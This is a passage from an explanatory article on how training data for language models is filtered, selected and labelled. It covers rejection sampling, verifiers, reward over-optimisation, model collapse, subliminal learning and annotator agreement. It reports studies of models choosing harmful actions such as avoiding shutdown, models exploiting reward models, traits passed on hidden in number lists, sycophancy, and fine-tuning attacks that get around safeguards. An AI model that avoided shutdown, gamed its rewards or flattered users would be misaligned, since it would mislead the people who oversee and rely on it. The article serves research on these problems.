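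The researchers trained four models. The first used ordinary data, and the second used the same data after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used the ordinary data plus about 1% model-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown, and counted how often it chose the harmful one. They had generated documents to match some of these questions but not others.

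| Training data | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary data had only a weak preference for good behaviour. Removing discussion of AI strengthened that preference, but adding good examples worked much better. Tice and colleagues note that the added documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen few such situations.

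The benefit persisted after a standard round of post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, so removing every description of bad behaviour may be unwise. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The models were small and chose between two written options, so these results are weak evidence about how a capable AI agent would act.

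O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering might work better for knowledge than for behaviour because precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents. A model that never sees those documents may not learn the facts, but a general tendency, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, can emerge without any particular document. Earlier studies that filtered toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

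### Limits and the case for filtering anyway

Even a good filter misses some pages. At the rates in the earlier example, a pool of 10 billion pages would still contain 500,000 hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short fragments in English pages, and that models which learn efficiently may need only a few missed examples. A capable model might also infer missing facts from the general science left in its training data. Text written by a model can also pass on hidden traits to models trained on it, and a filter for dangerous subjects can't detect them.

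Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking blocked the use of supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined them with fine-tuning.

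An attacker with access to a model's open weights can make unlimited attempts, and computing power is a minor obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks that each took about 17 hours on two processors, and they acknowledge that running one for a few thousand more steps would take very little extra computing power.

Filtering also raises concerns about testing and censorship. Testing a filter properly means pretraining new models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. *Position* (2026) argues that governments or companies could use filters to censor historical events or political viewpoints by removing them from training data.

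Supporters of filtering reply that it is useful even if attackers can get around it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty would be obtaining good training text, which takes expertise. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, although it is unclear how much of that an attacker would need to spend. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards. Among their models, those with both filtering and circuit breaking best resisted several kinds of attack.

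Filtering can also add protection to closed models, whose developers can already monitor prompts and answers. Filtered models can still use information in their prompts, which could even be an advantage for closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

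## Selecting among a model's own outputs

Rejection sampling uses a scorer to choose among answers that a model writes for the purpose, rather than among existing pages as a web filter does. It produced most of the examples in one stage of training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). How well the method works depends heavily on how often the scorer accepts a wrong answer.

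### Drawing and keeping answers

Rejection sampling has five steps:

1. A model writes k answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A scorer rates every answer.
3. The developer keeps the best answer to each prompt, or every answer that passes.
4. A program removes near-duplicates.
5. The model trains on the remaining answers with the usual next-token procedure.

In the version that *WHALE* (2026) defines, a frozen copy of the model writes the answers. The model then trains on the tokens in the accepted answers, but not on the user's prompt or tool results. The updated model writes the next batch.

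Keeping every passing answer would fill the dataset with easy problems, which the model passes most often. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a model that answers questions about weather data, therefore keeps at most two passing answers per question. It prefers answers with fewer code errors, then fewer turns, then shorter length. *SCOUT* (2026) keeps only the shortest passing answer, to encourage efficient searching.

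If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 92% |

The formula applies to a single problem, and using it with the average success rate for a whole set overestimates how many problems will be solved. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a small model found valid counterexamples to 35% of false theorems with one attempt each. If every theorem were equally hard, eight attempts would succeed on 97% of them, but the model reached only 64%. Most of the shortfall probably comes from theorems it almost never disproves.

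Extra attempts are also a poor substitute for a better model. *AuXSpec* (2026) compared two models that write formal specifications for programs. The one trained only by imitation solved 85.7% of problems within 256 attempts, while the one also trained with reinforcement learning solved 88.2% within eight.

### How scorers fail

An exact verifier checks an answer by a fixed procedure. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs unit tests, which are small checks that the code gives the right output for a given input. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules.

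These verifiers are rarely wrong about what they check, but they often check only part of what the model will learn from. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a coding answer of 6,945 tokens that contained a correct program followed by unrelated code for Android permissions. The answer passed because the verifier extracted and ran only the program, but a model trained on it would also learn to reproduce the unrelated code. Another passing answer to the same problem had 114 tokens. Similarly, proof checkers don't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question.

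Tests can also be too weak to catch incorrect solutions. DeepSeek needed tests for 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, so it had a language model write programs to generate them. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that caught known incorrect solutions. In software tasks, a model may find the official fix instead of working one out. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes preventing this by deleting all later changes from each code repository and blocking downloads from GitHub.

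A reward model can score answers that have no single correct version, such as a letter or a story. But because it learned to predict judgements from a limited set of examples, it may reward features that merely accompanied good answers, such as length.

An LLM grader can identify equivalent answers that are worded differently, which simple matching may miss. But its verdict can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the two answers it is comparing. When DeepSeek used a model to compare pairs of answers, it ran each comparison four times with the order randomised, averaged the scores, and dropped pairs whose scores differed only slightly. Averaging reduces errors that vary between runs, but not errors the grader makes every time.

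*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured how well a language model could check software repairs. The model rejected 73.0% of incorrect repairs after imitation training and 87.4% after reinforcement learning. When it chose among eight candidate repairs per problem, its choice was correct for 50.5% of problems. A random choice would have been correct for 36.0%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 60.7%. The trained verifier achieved about 59% of the possible gain over random choice.

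Developers can combine scorers so that each covers the others' weaknesses. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an LLM grader picks the most promising of several possible actions at each step of a software task. The developer keeps the finished attempt only if it passes the final tests.

### How many of the kept answers are right

A verifier's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It depends on the model's success rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false pass rate). The calculation is the same as for rare hazardous pages.

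Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers (its sensitivity) and 5% of wrong ones (its false pass rate). If the model succeeds 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 190 right answers and 40 wrong ones out of every 1,000 outputs, so 83% of the kept answers are right. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, only 16% of the kept answers are right. The table also includes the false pass rates of the two repair verifiers, 12.6% and 27%, with sensitivity assumed to be 95% throughout.

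| Model's success rate | Precision, 5% false passes | Precision, 12.6% false passes | Precision, 27% false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| 20% | 83% | 65% | 47% |
| 5% | 50% | 28% | 16% |
| 1% | 16% | 7% | 3% |

Drawing more answers does not improve precision. If the model is right 1% of the time and the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers, the developer collects about five wrong answers for every right one. An imperfect verifier therefore does the most damage on problems the model rarely solves, which are also the ones that could teach it most.

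One safeguard is to ignore problems where only one answer passes. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps a prompt only if at least two answers pass and at least two fail. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and writes 16 answers, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake. The chance that at least one passes is 56%, while the chance that at least two pass is 19%. The rule helps less if the verifier keeps missing the same mistake, because several wrong answers will then pass.

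### DeepSeek-R1 and later models

Meta used rejection sampling with reward models for the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training separate expert models for fields such as code and mathematics, then sampling their answers to train the final model. For creative writing and simple questions, a model wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

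To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first ran a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting model wrote several answers to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with fixed rules and others by having DeepSeek-V3 compare them with a reference answer. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained code blocks or long paragraphs, because it was hard to read. This produced about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came partly from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

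| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Approximate share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |

Mathematics and code made up about 92% of the tokens, probably in part because their answers are the easiest to check. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 from DeepSeek-V3's base model cost $294,000, of which about $10,000, for 5,000 processor-hours, went to creating the training examples.

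*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes Nvidia's 2026 model in more detail, although most of the answers Nvidia selected came from other companies' models. To train one of the specialised models that helped train the final model, Nvidia started with 95,164 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated solutions, and an open OpenAI model checked them against reference answers. Nvidia kept the 545,431 solutions marked correct, an average of nearly six per problem.

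Nvidia's checks varied widely in strictness. For programs that run on graphics processors, it rejected candidates that failed to compile or gave wrong numerical results, then kept the fastest of the rest. Two other filters did not establish that an answer was right. For one set of competition problems, Nvidia removed only solutions that failed to compile. For written mathematical proofs, it kept responses that had the requested structure and weren't cut off by the length limit.

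For software tasks, Nvidia also excluded attempts in which the model repeated the same edits without progress, spent most of its time reading files, or changed code without running any tests. Such attempts can still end in a correct repair, but training on them would teach the model bad habits.

Developers can also use rejected answers for training. Long training on multi-step tasks had made the smaller models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, prone to repeating themselves endlessly. The developers collected examples of this repetition from the models' outputs and used them in a short round of preference training to discourage it.

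### Does filtering answers help?

The most thorough public experiments found no clear benefit in removing wrong answers from training data. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 ablations on data for reasoning models. In each, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, usually on 31,600 questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

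To test answer filters, they generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of the answers that remained. The table shows their results with mathematics questions. The standard errors are about half a point.

| Answers kept | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9% |
| Random half | 41.6% |
| Shortest answers | 41.1% |
| Answers without non-English text | 41.1% |
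| Answers that an LLM grader accepted | 40.0% |
| Answers without long paragraphs | 38.0% |

No filter beat random selection. The LLM grader's selection scored 1.6 points lower than random selection, which is more than chance would easily explain. The worst filter removed long paragraphs, as DeepSeek had done for readability, and it did badly mainly because scores on code fell. Some filters helped slightly with code and science questions, but never enough to justify discarding half the data.

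This may be partly because DeepSeek-R1 was far stronger than the model learning from it, so even its wrong answers contained useful reasoning. A correctness filter also removes more answers to hard questions than to easy ones. Choosing better questions had a larger effect. In mathematics and code, keeping the questions that a language model rated difficult, or answered at greatest length, improved average scores by 4% to 6% over choosing questions at random.

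Models trained on answers from QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, outscored those trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 with mathematics, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher on several of the benchmarks. A developer who chooses a teacher model by its benchmark scores may therefore choose the wrong one.

Filtering seems to matter much more when a capable model learns from its own attempts at long tasks. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, a large open model, on its own attempts at 1,181 tasks. Training on unfiltered attempts lowered the model's average score over five benchmarks from 0.405 to 0.205, and its score on SWE-Bench, which tests software repairs, from 0.608 to 0.090. With filtered attempts, the average was 0.421. Filtering prevented these large drops, but the improvement over the original model came mostly from one benchmark,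 and two of the five scores fell slightly.

The two results are compatible because a small model can gain from a stronger model's imperfect answers, while a strong model has little to gain from training on its own failures. Training a model on its own answers may not improve it, even when the answers are filtered. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a small product-recommendation model generated eight answers per prompt and trained on the first that passed the filter. Its score went from 0.225 to 0.223.

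*T²PO* (2026) reports that a short round of rejection sampling prepared a model well for reinforcement learning, but that too many training passes weakened its reasoning. The researchers allowed no more than five.

### Choosing problems by success rate

In reinforcement learning, developers often select problems as well as answers, because a problem that the model always or never solves teaches it nothing. DeepSeek-R1's training method, called GRPO, shows why. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

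A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from.

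Developers therefore measure the model's success rate on each problem before training. Nvidia dropped competition problems that its model solved in all eight attempts, which left only about 3,500. Training on these raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, by 2.4 points. For an earlier model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes moving gradually from problems with high success rates to those with low ones. When progress stalled, Nvidia measured the rates again with the improved model, because hard problems might have become easy.

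The best difficulty for the problems is less certain. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compared several ranges of success rates for a model with 8 billion parameters. Problems that the model sometimes solved, but less than half the time, gave the best results. Easy problems alone gave the worst results, below even the unfiltered set. But a low success rate means lower precision, so preferring hard problems is safest where the verifier makes very few mistakes.

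The same selection can help when a model trains by imitation. For software repairs, *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that dropping problems on which every attempt had the same outcome raised the share of issues resolved from 54.2% to 57.8%. But for questions about images, *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that filtering by difficulty or answer length lowered scores. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety, and they kept all 583,000 examples.

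### Selecting too hard on a reward model

When a reward model does the scoring, sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one can eventually make the chosen answers worse, an effect called over-optimisation. For example, if the reward model slightly overrates confident, padded answers, the highest-scoring of four answers is probably good, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 may be the one whose score is most inflated by this flaw.

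Random scoring errors alone would normally make extra answers less useful. True quality falls as more answers are sampled only if the highest scores come disproportionately from the reward model's mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for choosing the best of N answers, however large N is.

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge huge numbers of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. The researchers used its judgements to train smaller reward models, selected answers with those, and scored the results with the gold model. For the best of n answers, the gold score fitted the curve

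R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, so it measures how hard the developer has selected. The constant α reflects the initial benefit of selection, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel it. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

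| Answers per prompt | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the decline. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) found the same rise and fall with reward models trained on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem, but neither removes it.

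With rejection sampling, the damage is limited because developers rarely draw thousands of answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can optimise much further against the reward model, since every step shifts the model a little towards answers the reward model scores highly. When DeepSeek trained a model on its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. For R1, it therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and used no reward models for reasoning problems.

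Stronger models may make over-optimisation worse. Nvidia reports that its models exploited weaknesses in reward models more often as they became larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model was smaller. It responded by building a reward model on Nemotron 3 Ultra itself that writes out its reasoning before scoring. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now has its model grade its own answers to hard-to-check tasks against written criteria, and trains it as a grader at the same time. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a model that grades itself may overlook the same mistakes it made when answering.

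### Model collapse

Training on model-written text over many generations risks model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when each model learns mainly from the previous one's output.

When models train on the outputs of earlier models, chance alone can cause rare facts to be lost. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model learns to write documents with the same proportion. If the next model trains on 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that none contains the fact. That model then can't pass it on, and each new generation can lose more. Rare facts, unusual styles and minority languages disappear first. Errors can also accumulate, because later models learn them as if they were true.

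This happens only if model-written text largely replaces the original data instead of adding to it, the cycle repeats, and nothing outside the cycle corrects the results. If developers keep the original documents in the training data, a fact that one model did not learn remains available to the next. A verifier also brings in outside information, since a test or a reference answer does not depend on what the model has learned.

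However, verification protects the accuracy of the selected outputs better than their variety. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) trained a model to predict whether a set of training data would cause a particular kind of bad behaviour. For each case, the original model wrote up to 20 predictions with reasoning, and the researchers kept the most accurate one if it was accurate enough. The original model tended to predict that nothing bad would happen, so its predictions passed far more often on harmless cases. Bad behaviour emerged in about a quarter of all cases but in only 12% of those that survived selection, so the selected set understated how common it was. The model trained on this set did worse than one trained on the outcomes alone.

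DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives the risk of model collapse as the reason. But a large amount of synthetic text does not cause collapse by itself. About 10 trillion tokens of *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining data are synthetic, and its models compete well with other open models of their size. This example covers only one generation of training, with a large amount of ordinary web text in the mix, so it does not test what happens when the cycle of generating text and training on it repeats.

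### Subliminal learning

A filter can also miss something that no individual example reveals. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models:

1. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
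2. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Before fine-tuning, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. This probably happens because the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, so training the student to imitate them also shifts it towards the preference. A filter that searches for words about wolves could not detect this pattern in the numbers.

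Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or very similar ones. Nief and colleagues found that it also depended on how the student was trained. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized set and weaker with a very small or very large one. It was absent when they trained all of the model's parameters instead.

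The result also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers was trained and tested with the same standard opening instructions. When it was tested without any, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

This may not hold for the largest models. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same limits apply. Rejection sampling also meets the base-model condition whenever a model trains on its own answers or on those of a version that shares its pretraining. A developer can reduce the risk by using answers from an unrelated model, but would then have to check those answers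 for flaws.

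## How human judgements become training labels

The people whose judgements train reward models differ in skill, taste and effort. Developers therefore check their work and combine several judgements of the same answer, and how they do this affects what the model learns.

### The four main tasks

Annotators write ideal answers, compare and correct answers, and flag harmful ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors wrote ideal answers for GPT-3 to imitate, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote many of the earliest prompts, because few of GPT-3's users were sending it instructions.

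For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap a great deal, and when OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting those examples at the expense of new ones.

Correcting an answer combines writing and comparing. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and could then edit it. If they did, the edited version ranked first, the original version second and the rejected answer last.

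OpenAI at first asked contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate about how someone might use the answer. It then asked narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contains violent content, gives harmful advice or denigrates a protected group.

### One comparison, from guideline to reward

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 40,000 comparisons for which Nvidia published its full guidelines. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions.

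Suppose a user asks why a loaf collapsed, and two models answer. The annotator first checks whether to skip the task, for instance because it contains personal information. They then score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, clarity, complexity and length. To compare the answers, they choose a number from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, or mark both as invalid. Helpfulness counts most, followed by correctness and clarity, while length and complexity should normally only break ties. The annotator explains the choice in a sentence or two. They may search the web but may not use a chatbot.

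Suppose five annotators choose −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. Nvidia keeps the three choices closest to one another, −2, −2 and −1. Their average is −1.67, which rounds to a stored label of −2, meaning that the first answer is better. The label does not show that two annotators preferred the second. If the three closest choices had been more than two points apart, Nvidia would have discarded the comparison.

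The label then helps to train a reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. It converts the difference between two answers' rewards, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a judge prefers answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the model gives the first answer a reward of 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which means a 69% probability that the first is preferred. As in pretraining, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the preference recorded in the label. If the label favours the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If it favours the second, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training changes the rewards more. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because the loss depends only on their difference. The formula doesn't account for how strong a preference was, so Nvidia used a scaled version that gives stronger preferences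 more weight.

Nvidia then used its English reward model for reinforcement learning on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

### Checking the annotators

Quality control usually starts with an entry test. OpenAI tested whether applicants could identify harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. For Nvidia's specialist tasks, annotators needed a relevant degree, experience as a software engineer or fluency in a language. But passing a test doesn't guarantee that annotators will agree with one another. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group that took no screening test agreed on 77.3%.

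Project managers also hide tasks with known answers among the real ones. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) did this in an experiment that imitated preference labelling. Two of the 25 items told participants which button to click, and 158 of the 400 participants failed this check. The study also excluded people who answered too fast or finished too few items, bringing the total excluded to 46.8% of participants. Someone clicking at random would have a 25% chance of passing two such items, but only a 3% chance of passing five.

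Hidden tasks work best where one answer is clearly correct. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preferences often have no true answer to check against, so vendors add reviewers. For an earlier Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that at least two people reviewed each annotation, in addition to automated checks.

Even careful annotators change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that perfect agreement between different people is an unrealistic target.

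### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who both usually choose the first answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator chose independently at their usual rates. Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of comparisons and each chooses the first answer 70% of the time. By chance, both would choose the first answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and the second in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each annotator chose the first answer half the time, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

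Correcting for chance agreement matters most when annotators choose one option almost every time. In one check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use a remembered preference, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, so kappa was −0.01. The annotators had accepted almost everything, so their agreement doesn't show whether they could spot the items that should be rejected.

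For scales like Nvidia's, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Nvidia reports 0.89 for its finished dataset, but calculated this after removing outlying choices and divisive comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappas calculated without removing disagreements: 0.39 for an earlier Nvidia dataset and 0.27 for MultiPref, which has four annotators per comparison. A high kappa in a published dataset may therefore result from filtering as much as from agreement among the annotators.

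### Weighting annotators by accuracy

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each annotator's accuracy from the labels themselves. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of labelled videos, describes the procedure:

1. Estimate the correct label for each item from all the annotators' labels.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these estimates to calculate their error rates.
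3. Estimate the correct labels again, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose one annotator flags an answer as harmful and two others don't. The first is right 95% of the time and each of the others 60%. If harmful and harmless answers are equally common, the likelihood of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for a harmful answer and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for a harmless one. The probability that the answer is harmful is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%, although the majority voted the other way.

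The full method uses a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table showing how often the annotator gives each possible label for each correct label. This distinguishes an annotator who misses harmful answers from one who flags harmless ones. Known answers make the estimates more reliable. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled videos, held the labels of a trusted subset fixed and used them to set the annotators' starting error rates.

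*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes annotators make errors independently, given the true label. If most annotators share a bias, such as trusting long answers, the method will rate them as accurate and the others as less accurate. It also assumes that each item belongs to one of a few classes. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from LLM graders, points out that this assumption is wrong when quality varies continuously.

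### Error and real disagreement

Dawid–Skene treats every disagreement as an annotator's mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) instead separates noise, caused by things like inattention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. Clearer instructions can reduce the noise, but they can't remove differences in what people prefer.

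Much of the disagreement over chatbot answers seems to reflect real differences in preference. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of those in the Nvidia dataset. They recorded the causes in samples of these conflicts, often finding more than one per comparison. Errors in the answers contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the Nvidia one, while differences in length contributed in 38% and 44%. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

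Majority voting discards the size of the split, so a 3–2 vote produces the same label as a 5–0 vote. A reward model trained on all five votes from a 3–2 split minimises the Bradley–Terry loss by predicting a 60% preference, which is a reward difference of about 0.41. If the model is trained on only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

However, keeping every vote may not be enough for a reward model to distinguish answers people disagreed about from those they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on all the individual judgements, but the difference in reward between two answers was still about the same in both cases. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each answer distinguished the two cases better.

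Majority voting can also discard the views of particular groups, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. But a small panel can't show whether this has happened. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split among a post's three annotators could mean one of them misread the post.

A more basic objection is that some annotators have no preference to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about. It recommends repeating some items, rewording others, and giving less weight to annotators whose answers change without reason. In public feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This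 shows that the labels depend on who remains in the panel, but not which panel was right. Consistency checks also miss people who consistently interpret the question differently, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive rather than informative.

### Preferences for length and confidence

Annotators' habits can reach a model even when the guidelines discourage them. Nvidia told its annotators that length should rarely matter. Yet its English reward model scored a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, and above a long-winded wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For the reward model trained on other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different annotators and different prompts may both have contributed to the difference between the two models.

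Reward models can also exaggerate such habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined the training data of several popular reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, the data favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers also rewrote answers to add a single feature, such as padding, jargon or vagueness, and asked both people and models to choose between versions. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The added features made models considerably more likely to choose an answer, but people slightly less likely. Some of the training labels came from language models, however, so human habits can't account for all of the bias. *WorldPM* (2025) found that reliance on length and formatting declined as reward models and their training data grew.

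*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators were less likely to notice errors in assertive answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), annotators penalised expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty. A reward model also scored hedged statements lower, with an average of −1.86 compared with 4.03 for plain ones. A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty may therefore be training it on data that discourages this.

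### How much sycophancy comes from annotators

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a slight bias among annotators can have a large effect. In its idealised account, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

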